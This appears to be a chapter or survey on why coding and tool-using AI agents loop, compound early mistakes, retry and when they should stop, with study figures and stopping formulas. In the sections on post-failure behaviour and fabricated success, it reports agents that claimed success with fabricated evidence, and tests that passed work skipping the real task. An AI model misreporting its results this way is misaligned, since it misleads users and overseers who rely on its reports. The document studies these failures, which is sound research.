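In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) read 40 bug-fixing runs from each of three agents, RepairAgent, OpenHands and AutoCodeRover, and labelled by hand how each thought, action and result related to the next. About ten of each agent's runs were successful. An action counted as a repetition if it matched the previous action and its parameters, such as rerunning a test without changing the code. Bouzenia and Pradel also recorded when a result had little or no effect on the next action.

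The table gives both as percentages of consecutive pairs of steps.

| Agent | Repeated actions, successful runs | Repeated actions, failed runs | Ignored results, successful runs | Ignored results, failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 5.3 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| OpenHands | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| AutoCodeRover | 0.0 | 7.3 | 21.7 | 27.2 |

Repetition and ignored results were more common in failed runs for all three agents. The numbers for successful runs are unreliable, though. AutoCodeRover takes only about six steps per run, so its roughly ten successful runs contain only about 50 pairs. The agents also used different models, and RepairAgent ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old.

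Failed RepairAgent runs often contained several proposed fixes in a row. The agent tended to note only that the last fix had failed and that it needed another, without explaining why. OpenHands and AutoCodeRover sometimes wrote one fix after another without testing in between, so they had no new evidence to guide the later ones. In one RepairAgent run, the agent had a correct patch by its sixth step but accidentally submitted an empty fix while trying to refine it. It then became confused about what had worked and continued until step 38.

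These frequencies can't be compared directly because they measure different things. If an agent makes the same call three times in a row in a run of 100 steps, Seah and colleagues count the whole run as repetitive, while Bouzenia and Pradel would count two repeated pairs out of the 99 pairs of consecutive steps. Nanda and colleagues report a figure of about 5 percent for agents at Meta, which is also a share of runs but includes similar calls as well as identical ones. None of these studies gives a separate frequency for alternating calls or for fix–break–revert.

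### Do longer runs fail more often?

Earlier studies found that failed runs are longer than successful ones, as we would expect if agents get stuck. But task difficulty could also explain the difference, because hard tasks take more steps whether or not the agent succeeds, and agents fail them more often.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) separated the two using 9,374 runs by 19 agents. The agents combined eight harnesses with 14 models, from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Nearly all the agents had attempted all 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

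Mehtiyev and Assunção found that for all 19 agents, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by between 14 and 112 percent. But when they compared different agents on the same bug, using the 416 bugs that some agents fixed and others did not, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. Successful runs were longer on 263 of these bugs (63 percent).

Long runs do not fail more often than short ones when task difficulty is held constant. This doesn't show that extra steps cause success, because the second comparison is between different agents, and stronger agents may read and test more. Completely separating agent strength from task difficulty would require many runs of one agent on one bug, but each agent ran only once per bug.

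How an agent uses its steps is more informative than how many it takes. Two agents spent 32 steps each on the same bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. One, using GPT-4, edited the code in its first step and then alternated between new edits and runtime errors until the end. The other, using Kimi K2, read the code first and reached a passing test after a series of failed edits. In another task, GPT-4 found the correct file but then made 28 edits with syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

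Across the 19 agents, those that waited longer before their first edit fixed more bugs, with a correlation of 0.68. Those that spent more of their first ten steps editing fixed fewer (−0.78). The share of steps spent on testing had a weaker positive correlation with success, at 0.50, but one agent fixed 78 percent of the bugs with almost no testing. Each agent's habits hardly changed with the size of the fix a bug needed. These correlations come from comparing old models with new ones, so they can't show that GPT-4 would have done much better by reading first.

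An agent can also pursue a wrong diagnosis without any visible sign of trouble. All the agents failed on the same 55 bugs, although 12 of these needed changes to at most ten lines in a single file. The best agents found the right file in all 12 cases, but in ten of them the agent misjudged where to change the code or how much to change, usually by treating a symptom instead of the cause.

One of these bugs was in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. On high-resolution screens, Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution for display. When a user saved a figure, Matplotlib stored the doubled value, then doubled it again when the figure was reloaded. The best agent spent 61 steps on four display files, trying to prevent the doubling. The official fix was three lines that store the original value when the figure is saved. In cases like this, the agents' patches ran and passed the agents'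 own tests, so the agents saw no error message to show that they had solved the wrong problem.

### How an early mistake grows

An error cascade occurs when later actions build on a mistake and extend it. Zhao and colleagues traced how these cascades develop in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that scores command-line tasks only by the final state of the computer. They ran or collected attempts by seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, in each of three harnesses. After removing incomplete runs and tasks that some model-harness combinations had not finished, they had 1,794 runs on 89 tasks. Of those runs, 1,184 had failed.

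Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run, and two people then checked the full transcript and settled them. In every failed run, they marked up to three moments:

- The decisive error is the mistake that determined the eventual failure. It need not be the agent's first mistake.
- The loss of recoverability is the point after which the agent never got back on course.
- The first visible sign is the earliest output that showed something was wrong.

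In one example, a GPT-5 agent had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, it ran a command to find the repository and move into it, and the command printed nothing. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a silent failure. If the search finds no repository, the command the agent wrote reduces to `cd .`, which is valid and keeps the shell in the current directory, so the shell reports no error.

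The agent assumed it was in the repository. By step 6, it had settled on the wrong directory, and it then wrote every page of the site there without an error. At step 23, it tried to record its work in Git and got the message `fatal: not a git repository`. The message was accurate and clear, but it came 21 steps after the mistake.

The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, and the median point after which the run could not be recovered was about step 12. In runs where a visible sign of the error appeared, the median first sign came at about step 16. A typical agent therefore got no clear evidence of its mistake until more than halfway through the run.

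Agents had a median of one step to correct the mistake before the run became unrecoverable. The median mistake came at step 7 and the median loss of recoverability at step 12, but the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the differences. In 39 percent of failed runs, the run became unrecoverable at the same step as the mistake. The window was longer than ten steps in 239 runs, about a fifth.

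Zhao and colleagues label a run "unrecoverable" in hindsight, when they saw no recovery, and they say explicitly that recovery may still have been possible. The website agent, for example, could have copied its pages into the right directory after step 23. Measuring the real chance of recovery would require restarting many copies of the agent from the same point and counting how many succeed. Zhao and colleagues did not do this, so step 12 is not a point after which an agent should give up.

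This point is also hard to recognise during a run. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening portions of 600 runs, half of them failures, and asked whether each run had already become unrecoverable. When the model answered yes, it was right 82 percent of the time. But it identified only 18.2 percent of the runs that were past this point, or 28.8 percent when it was also given the task's main requirements. It flagged fewer than 9 percent of failures in advance.

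Knowing the requirements helped most in cases where the agent had ignored one of them, raising the share caught from 3 to 22 percent. An observer that doesn't know what the user asked for can't easily tell an agent doing the wrong task competently from one doing the right task.

### What starts a cascade

Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors into three groups. In 57.9 percent of failed runs, the agent already had the information it needed, or could easily have checked it, but ignored, forgot or misunderstood it. In 32.8 percent, it lacked the necessary knowledge or skill. Environment faults and a few unclassified cases made up the rest. The first group was the largest for all 21 combinations of model and harness, accounting for 44 to 80 percent of failures.

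The most common cause, at 30.7 percent, was a false premise, as in the `sudo` and website examples. Misreading an output or error message started only 4.4 percent of the failures, and continuing despite contrary evidence started another 4.1 percent. Clearer error messages alone would therefore have prevented few of these mistakes, though they might have helped the agents recover.

### What agents do after losing their way

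Only 18 percent of the failed runs ended soon after they became unrecoverable, and in the rest the agents kept working. The table sorts the failed runs by what the agent mostly did once the run was unrecoverable.

| Main behaviour | Share of failed runs | Share of all wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped or admitted failure quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
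| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents that repaired the wrong problem wasted the most steps. They had noticed that something was wrong, and each repair could look reasonable by itself, but they never reconsidered the cause. Agents that repeated the same approach wasted somewhat fewer steps. Together, the two groups accounted for 39 percent of failed runs and 68 percent of wasted steps. A repeated approach here means essentially the same strategy, so the 15 percent figure is not comparable with Seah and colleagues' counts of identical calls.

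Looping is probably more common than Zhao and colleagues found, because they left out runs that timed out or ended abnormally, and an agent in an endless loop is especially likely to time out.

### How successful runs recovered

In 71 percent of the 610 successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed recovery attempts took a median of 12.

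Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent should reconsider its diagnosis once a repair takes much longer than a typical successful one. The advice is sensible, but the fact that failed repairs are longer than successful ones is weak evidence for it. A successful repair ends when the agent solves the problem, while a failed one can continue until the run ends, so failed repairs would tend to be longer even if extra steps did no harm.

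Error signals appeared in 74 percent of successful runs and 72 percent of failed ones, but the agents' responses to them differed more. In successful runs, 92 percent of agents responded to at least one signal, compared with 37 percent of agents in failed runs before the point of no recovery. Some of this gap may come from how Zhao and colleagues counted, because successful runs have no such cut-off and their agents had longer to respond. Even so, the gap is consistent with Bouzenia and Pradel's finding that agents in failed runs more often ignored the result they had just received.

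Changing direction can also help. Bouzenia and Pradel found that 26.1 percent of pairs of consecutive actions in RepairAgent's successful runs had no direct connection between the two actions, compared with 16.7 percent in its failed runs. Many of these pairs were moves to a new phase of work, such as from locating a bug to fixing it. In one OpenHands run, the agent read the same part of the code for six steps, then switched to reproducing the bug, which led to testing and possible fixes.

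### Fabricated success

Some agents that failed reported success. In 26 percent of the failed runs, the agent fabricated evidence of success at some point, though this was the main thing it did for the rest of the run in only 15 percent. Anyone who relied on the agent's final message would have counted these runs as successes. Terminal-Bench counted them as failures because its tests check the state of the computer rather than the agent's report.

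Zhao and colleagues found that 84 percent of fabrication cases began at or after the loss of recoverability, which they define as the point after which no correct repair follows. They argue from this that fabrication is a response to failure rather than a cause of it. But an agent that invents a result usually stops making real repairs, so the fabrication itself could have put the run past that point. Some agents might have found a solution if they had reported the problem and kept working.

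### Missing an available alternative

An agent can also get stuck when a tool stops working. Wang, Hager and colleagues (*Hell or High Water*, 2025) tested whether agents could then find another way to finish the task. They wrote 830 database questions and gave agents a search tool for finding useful functions among 4,450. Every question had at least two solutions that used different functions. When an agent called a function from one solution, the software could disable it and tell the agent that it was unavailable and to try a different one, but at least one solution always still worked.

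The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | All functions working | First choice disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.1 | 35.3 |

Every model lost more than a third of its correct answers. Larger models answered more questions but were not clearly better at handling the disabled function.

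These agents received a clear message to try something else, but it did not specify what to try. In 53 to 66 percent of the failures, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. In another 12 to 26 percent, it appeared but the agent never used it. Repeated calls to the disabled function did not cause most of the failures. When Wang and colleagues listed only the three functions a question needed, Qwen2.5 lost little accuracy after one stopped working. With 78 irrelevant functions added to the list, its accuracy fell below 40 percent.

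*Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a benchmark of agents with unreliable tools, provides evidence that agents get stuck more because they don't know what is wrong than because they can't fix it. Both strong and weak models often just retried after their first failed call. Giving agents a brief explanation of the fault in the tool environment after they failed a task turned most of the failures into successes.

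Wang and colleagues also tested agents on questions they could not answer with the functions provided, so the best response was to stop. Llama 3.3 often stopped before using all its turns, while Qwen2.5 usually kept trying. In the ordinary version of the test, which had a solution, correct answers took fewer turns than wrong ones.

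## When does another attempt raise the chance of success?

An agent may fail its first attempt because of bad luck on a task it can usually do, or because it can't do the task at all. Another attempt is much more useful in the first case. The harness has no direct way to distinguish the two cases, so it has to estimate the chance of success from what has happened so far. The simplest estimate treats every attempt as independent and is usually far too optimistic.

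### Independent attempts

Recall that if every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened before, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

*P*(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.3, the chance of at least one success is 30, 51, 66, 76 and 83 percent after one to five attempts. The gains shrink only because fewer runs are still unsolved. A run that has failed four times still has a 30 percent chance on its fifth attempt. Under this assumption, if the first attempt was worth making, so is every later one until the run succeeds.

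*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the formula does not estimate how real agents behave, because their attempts are correlated. This can happen because some tasks are harder than others, or because the agent can see its earlier attempts when it tries again.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance of solving each task in one half of a benchmark and a 10 percent chance of solving each task in the other half. Its average success rate is 50 percent, so the formula gives a success rate of 87.5 percent after three attempts. The true figure is 63.5 percent, the average of 99.9 percent for the easy tasks and 27.1 percent for the hard ones.

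The formula overestimates the chance of success because each round removes mostly easy tasks. After one attempt at every task, nine in ten of the unsolved tasks are hard, so the success rate falls to 18 percent on the second attempt and 11 percent on the third, even though no task has become harder and the agent has not become worse.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in real data. They examined attempts by the Pythia family of models at 128 mathematics problems, and repeated attempts to break the safeguards of commercial models with 159 harmful prompts. On each single problem or prompt, the failure rate fell exponentially, as the formula says. Averaged over all of them, it fell much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts:

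average failure rate after *k* attempts ≈ *C* · *k*^(−*b*)

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this slow decline appears when enough tasks have a success rate close to zero. One model, Llama 3 8B, did not show it because every harmful prompt eventually worked on that model, so there were no nearly impossible prompts to slow the average decline.

The exponent *b* determines how quickly additional attempts reduce the unsolved share. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, measured it at 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. At that value, doubling the number of attempts reduces the unsolved share by only 21 percent, and halving it takes nearly eight times as many attempts.

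Meir and colleagues also give a formula for the next attempt. If the success rates of the tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters α and β, then after *n* failures the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

*q*ₙ = α / (α + β + *n*)

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, the first attempt succeeds 60 percent of the time. The chance that the next attempt succeeds falls to 30 percent after one failure, 20 percent after two and 15 percent after three.

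Coding agents' success rates over repeated attempts can fall far below what they would be if the attempts' outcomes were statistically independent. Yang cites two agents that made fresh, separate attempts at each bug. USEagent fixed 33.2 percent of bugs on the first attempt and 49.5 percent within five, but with independent outcomes it would have fixed 86.7 percent within five. OpenHands went from 26.8 to 44.1 percent, compared with an expected 79.0 percent. Yang attributes both gaps to task difficulty, since no attempt could see an earlier one.

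### Attempts made in sight of earlier failures

In Yang's own model, a failed attempt left in the transcript lowers the chance of success from *p*₀ to *p*₁ for every later attempt. If the first attempt fails, the agent has *K* − 1 attempts left, and at least one of them succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*₁)^(*K*−1). The total chance of success is therefore

*P*(*K*) = *p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀)[1 − (1 − *p*₁)^(*K*−1)]

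If *p*₁ equals *p*₀, this becomes the formula for independent attempts.

Yang applies the model to figures from Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*. Verdent, a commercial coding agent, fixed 76.1 percent of the benchmark's bugs at the first attempt and 81.2 percent within three. With independent attempts, it would have fixed 1 − 0.239³, or 98.6 percent. Putting the measured figures into Yang's formula gives

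0.812 = 0.761 + 0.239[1 − (1 − *p*₁)²]

(1 − *p*₁)² = 0.787, so *p*₁ = 0.113

On this reading, one failure in the transcript cuts an attempt's chance of success from 76.1 to 11.3 percent. The agent would then need 15 attempts for a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once, rather than the three it would need if attempts were independent. Yang concludes that clearing the context before each retry would let the agent solve 21 percent more tasks in three attempts.

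### Another explanation of the same figures

Yang reports that the model fits Verdent's result with an error below 0.001. But Yang could set *p*₁ to any value and had only one number to match, the success rate at three attempts, so an exact fit was guaranteed and is not evidence that contamination occurred.

Unequal difficulty produces the same two figures without any contamination. Suppose a share *s* of the bugs is solvable, each with probability *q* per attempt, and the agent can never solve the rest. Then

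*s* · *q* = 0.761

*s* · [1 − (1 − *q*)³] = 0.812

Dividing the second equation by the first and writing *r* for 1 − *q* gives 1 + *r* + *r*² = 1.067. The solution is *r* = 0.063, so *q* is about 94 percent and *s* about 81 percent. In this account, the first attempt solves nearly every bug the agent is able to solve, and the next two attempts solve almost all the rest.

The two accounts agree at one and three attempts but differ elsewhere, as the table shows in percentages of bugs fixed.

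| Attempts | Independence | Yang's model | 81% solvable, 19% impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.1 | 76.1 | 76.1 |
| 2 | 94.3 | 78.8 | 80.9 |
| 3 | 98.6 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| 5 | 99.9 | 85.2 | 81.2 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 91.9 | 81.2 |

The two accounts also lead to opposite advice. In Yang's model, a fourth attempt has the same 11.3 percent chance of success as the second, and clearing the transcript helps a great deal. In the other account, the second attempt has a 20 percent chance, the third has less than 2 percent, and clearing the transcript has no effect.

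Verdent's description of the test does not specify whether later attempts could see the earlier ones, so the shared context is Yang's interpretation. The description allows "up to three consecutive attempts on the same issue" and compares this with programmers who try something and roll it back. Verdent also tested 100 of the bugs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its thinking mode, and the success rate rose from 82 percent with one attempt to 88 percent within three. Applying Yang's formula to those figures gives a *p*₁ of 18 percent, but the sample is too small to draw much from the difference.

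The prediction of 98.6 percent is also doubtful because the 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, with one try per bug, all failed on the same 55 of the benchmark's 500 bugs. An agent with a clean transcript would have to solve most of those 55 to reach 98.6 percent.

Both accounts are probably partly right, since real tasks are not simply possible or impossible and a visible failure can do some harm. Two success rates aren't enough to separate the causes. A proper test would run one agent on the same bugs with and without its failures in the transcript, as Verma did with small models on short programs.

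### How quickly repair stops working

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured the returns from successive rounds of repair. Eighteen models each wrote solutions to the HumanEval problems and had up to five further rounds to debug their failures. For each model, Adnan and Kuhn fitted an exponential curve:

*E*(*t*) = *E*₀ · e^(−λ*t*)

*E*(*t*) is the effectiveness of round *t*, *E*₀ is the share of problems solved at the first attempt, and λ is the rate of decay. Each round is e^(−λ) times as effective as the one before. GPT-3.5-Turbo had a λ of 1.33, so each of its rounds was about 26 percent as effective as the last, while Qwen2.5-Coder, with a λ of 0.46, kept about 63 percent. Rearranging the formula gives the round by which effectiveness has fallen by a chosen percentage θ:

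*t*(θ) = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ

The fall reaches 80 percent by the second round for GPT-3.5-Turbo and the fourth for Qwen2.5-Coder, rounding up to whole rounds. Gains in Verma's experiment were also largest early, with about half of the total coming in the first two rounds.

Adnan and Kuhn describe the decline as models losing their ability to debug. But the curve would fall even if each model debugged equally well in every round, because the easy problems are solved first and the harder ones remain. The curve also fits some models poorly, including a 2023 version of GPT-4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 93.9 percent of the problems on its first attempt and the rest within about two rounds, which left too few data points to fit a curve.

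Their second experiment is better evidence that earlier failures do harm. They kept the total at six attempts but erased the conversation once the fitted curve had fallen by either 50 or 80 percent, so that the model started again from the original problem. For the nine models tested, the 50 percent threshold came after one to three rounds. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | No restart | Restart at 50% decay | Restart at 80% decay |
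|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3 | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 66.5 | 72.0 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 82.3 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0 | 88.4 | 91.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3 | 93.9 | 96.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 94.2 | 95.1 | 94.5 |
| Devstral 24B | 94.5 | 93.9 | 95.1 |

Task difficulty can't easily explain these gains, because each model had the same problems and the same number of attempts in every column. The five weakest models gained between 4 and 10 points from the earlier restart. The four strongest changed by at most 3 points in either column, or about five of the 164 problems. These four had little room to improve, but the pattern also agrees with Verma's finding that stronger models lose less from seeing their failures.

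### Fresh attempts and longer runs in newer models

A model can use extra computation to make several separate attempts, which researchers call parallel scaling, or to continue or revise one attempt, which they call sequential scaling. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, compared the two on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. They tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the detailed results for longer runs cover only five.

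Going from one separate attempt to four raised the share of tasks with at least one success by about half. But the agents often picked a wrong attempt over a right one, so their final answers did not reflect the whole gain. Using GPT-5 as an outside judge generally worked worse than letting each model judge its own attempts.

In the sequential test, the harness prompted an agent to keep working whenever it tried to stop, until its transcript reached a set length. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell. Qwen3-235B improved on search tasks until its transcript reached 112,000 tokens, but not reliably after that. Summarising the history or adding feedback from GPT-5 did not remove the plateau. This test is harsher than retrying after a failure because the agent had to continue even when it was already right, and some correct answers became wrong.

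According to *SWE-Master* (2026), raising a coding agent's limit from 25 to 150 turns greatly improved its bug fixing, though the gains levelled off beyond about 125 turns. These gains do not show that repeated repairs were working, because a low limit may cut an agent off while it is still reading the code.

The most recent comparison, *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Bangji Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers five cheap reasoning models and also reports cost. (The contamination model is by Zhanfu Yang.) The table gives the percentage of tasks solved and the average cost per task for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Both longer procedures had a token limit four times that of a single attempt.

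| Tasks | Single attempt | Parallel candidates | Review and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60) | 76.7% ($0.051) | 86.7% ($0.176) | 80.0% ($0.096) |
| Programming (100) | 99.0% ($0.013) | 96.0% ($0.077) | 98.0% ($0.017) |
| App workflows (160) | 48.7% ($0.020) | 50.6% ($0.026) | 34.4% ($0.030) |
| Command line (30) | 10.0% ($0.307) | 10.0% ($0.438) | 0.0% ($0.204) |

In mathematics and programming, the parallel procedure generated three full answers and had the model choose one. This was impossible in the app workflows and at the command line, because actions there change the environment and the agent cannot undo them. In those settings, the model instead compared several plans and carried out one, which made almost no difference.

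For revision, the workflows had the model review its progress after every two turns and add its own advice to the transcript. With these reviews, it completed 23 fewer tasks and spent 50% more. The reviews happened whether or not anything had gone wrong, so the result is a reason for caution about routine self-review rather than about retrying after an error.

Four of the five models had room to improve in programming, while DeepSeek had almost none. When each model wrote two programs and the harness kept the one that passed more of the problem's published examples, the five models together gained 31 solutions and lost none. When each model wrote three programs and chose among them itself, the models together gained 18 solutions and lost 61. Much of that loss came from judging stages that returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases changed the average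 result from a loss of 8.6 points to a gain of 3.6.

Sequential attempts can build on partial progress, but models seldom realise this advantage. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) examined why. Three models revised their answers to mathematics problems and games without feedback from the task. In 53.8 percent of runs, the model had entered an "attractor" within four rounds, a set of similar answers that it was unlikely to leave.

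An attractor does no harm if it contains the right answer. To estimate how often attractors do harm, Rance and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same question that had both ended in attractors. In 15.4 percent of the pairs, one run's attractor contained only wrong answers while the other's included a right one, showing that the model could find it. They calculate that escaping such traps would raise accuracy by at least 5.8 points. Switching between models during a run reduced the trapping, and the revised answers then included a right one for 3.3 points more of the problems than the same number of separate attempts did.

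Scoring rules can bias these comparisons. In the GPT-5.5 test in *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026), parallel sampling earns credit if any attempt succeeds, but sequential refinement earns credit only for its last answer. A sequential run that reached the right answer and then replaced it with a wrong one would therefore count as a failure.

### Conditions that favour a retry

An unchanged retry makes sense when the fault is transient, as long as the harness waits first. Five requests sent within a second may all hit the same outage, so together they are only slightly more likely to succeed than a single request.

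When the agent's own work caused the failure, a fresh attempt helps if the agent sometimes succeeds at similar tasks and its attempts differ in substance. Retrying adds little if the model gives almost all its probability to the same wrong approach, or if it can't do the task.

Continuing from a failed attempt is most promising when the feedback identifies something the model can change, such as a missing argument. In that case, the second call may be far more likely to succeed than the first. Without such feedback, continuing is worthwhile mainly when the attempt contains progress that would take a lot of work to redo.

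The harness also needs a way to detect that an attempt failed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends labelling an evaluation "oracle-assisted" if the agent retries only because the evaluator found the first answer wrong. Verdent's three-attempt figure counts a bug as fixed if any attempt passes the benchmark's official tests, which a working programmer would not have. Without them, an agent may stop early because a wrong answer passes its own tests.

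### A rule for stopping

Let *V* be the value of completing the task, *c* the cost of one more attempt, and *q*ₙ the chance that the next attempt succeeds after *n* failures. Another attempt is worth making when

*q*ₙ · *V* > *c*

The cost should include the model calls, the tests, the time lost and any expected damage from the attempt. It often rises during a run because the model processes a longer transcript each time. The rule leaves out the cost of earlier attempts because it can't be recovered, but their failure lowers *q*ₙ.

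Suppose a completed task is worth $4 and each attempt costs $0.50. An attempt then needs a chance of success above 12.5 percent to pay for itself. The table uses the beta formula with α = 0.6 and β = 0.4. All the figures are invented.

| Failures so far | Chance of success next time | Expected value | Expected value minus cost | Try again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | $2.40 | +$1.90 | Yes |
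| 1 | 30% | $1.20 | +$0.70 | Yes |
| 2 | 20% | $0.80 | +$0.30 | Yes |
| 3 | 15% | $0.60 | +$0.10 | Yes |
| 4 | 12% | $0.48 | −$0.02 | No |

The agent should stop after four failures. Someone who assumed the attempts were independent would still give the fifth a 60 percent chance of success and value it at $2.40, five times too much. The agent only needs to look one attempt ahead here because the chance of success keeps falling. If the fault is transient, the chance may rise, and it may be better to wait and try later.

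A developer can estimate *q*ₙ from past runs by taking the tasks that failed *n* times and finding the fraction that succeeded on the next attempt. The estimate holds only for the procedure that produced it, so repairs and clean restarts need separate counts. The developer can use the same rule to compare different next steps. In the app workflows, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 92.5 percent of the tasks in one attempt at $0.097 each, so passing a failed task to a stronger model may be better than making another cheap attempt.

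An agent with other tasks waiting should move on sooner. In the example, a second attempt at a failed task has a 30 percent chance of success, while a first attempt at a new task has a 60 percent chance for the same $0.50. Meir and colleagues prove that, when attempts are independent and a verifier checks them, the best way to spend a fixed budget is to try every task once, move the failures to the back of the queue, and repeat. On SWE-bench Lite, this method solved as many bugs as working on each one until it was fixed, with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts. The saving is large because working on each bug until it is fixed means endlessly retrying bugs the agent can't fix. A harness that already stops after a few failures would save much less.

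## What if the feedback is wrong or can be gamed?

The stopping rule in the previous section depends on a tool, a test or another model to report whether an attempt has failed, and that report may be wrong. An agent that retries until a check passes will sometimes stop at a wrong answer, and each retry is another chance for a wrong answer to pass.

### Three ways a signal misleads

A silent failure does not trigger a retry from the harness, and later work builds on the fault. One such failure left an agent building a website in the wrong directory.

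Agents rarely find such faults by themselves. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on extending software features over two to ten stages. Each agent built on its own earlier code and never saw the results of the hidden tests that scored each stage. In 94.9 percent of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent didn't notice the earlier failure. Agents noticed it in 50 stages and repaired the error in 34 of them. These agents were told nothing about the failure, and a tool that wrongly reports success might make them even less likely to look for one.

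A false verdict is an incorrect answer from the verifier. A test of the `mean` function that expects 1 for an empty list will reject correct code, while a test suite that never tries an empty list will accept the faulty version. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of reviving old software with coding agents, reports an audit of its own tests that found 28 defects. Of these, 24 made tests reject correct work and 2 made them accept wrong work. A false rejection sends the agent back to change something that already works, and a false pass ends the run with the fault still in place.

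A check can also reward something other than the task. One of the two defects that let wrong work pass was in a fluid-dynamics task, where the test gave full marks to a 134-line program that skipped the simulation. The three strongest models had written real solvers, but the test did not require one, so their scores could not reflect this.

### Retrying against an imperfect verifier

Suppose that an attempt is right with probability *p*, and that the verifier accepts every right answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability *f*. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

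*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If *f* is 0.05 and *p* is 0.5, the verifier accepts 500 right answers and 25 wrong ones in 1,000 attempts, so 95 percent of the accepted answers are right. If *p* is 0.02, it accepts 20 right answers and 49 wrong ones, and only 29 percent are right. The verifier accepts the same fraction of wrong answers in both cases, but the harder task produces many more of them.

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so retrying can't raise this share. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, drew the consequence that accuracy has a ceiling however much computation a developer buys. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of ending with a right answer within *N* independent attempts. If *s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*f* is the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt, then

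*S*(*N*) = (*p*/*s*) · [1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*]

For the hard task with *p* = 0.02 and *f* = 0.05, this gives the following outcomes.

| Attempts allowed | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 93% |
| 10 | 15% | 36% | 49% |
| 50 | 28% | 69% | 3% |
| Unlimited | 29% | 71% | 0% |

Retrying produces more right answers here, but it also replaces some visible failures with wrong answers that look finished.

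False rejections matter less. As Stroebl and colleagues point out, if a verifier never accepts wrong answers, rejecting correct ones only leads to extra attempts. But if it accepts some wrong answers, each extra attempt is another chance to accept one. In the example, a verifier that rejected half of all correct answers would lower the ceiling from 29 to 17 percent.

### How often wrong answers pass

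Stroebl and colleagues measured false passes on HumanEval and MBPP by accepting programs that passed each benchmark's original tests, then checking them against a much larger set of tests. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because GPT-4o's first answers were right more often than those models' accepted programs.

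The ceiling is fixed for a single task, but across a whole benchmark, accepted answers are less likely to be right on later attempts because the easy tasks tend to be accepted early, leaving mostly hard ones. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues classed 58 percent of the tasks as easy, with an 87 percent chance of success per attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13 percent chance. A wrong program passed a quarter of the time. With these values, 84 percent of the programs accepted on the first attempt are right, compared with 58 percent on the second and 42 percent on the third.

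When to stop therefore depends on how much harm a false pass does, even if computation is free. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, an attempt is worth making only when more than half of the programs accepted on that attempt are right, so this model should stop after two attempts. If a wrong program does twice as much harm, the model should stop after one attempt, and if it does ten times as much, the model should not attempt the task at all. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

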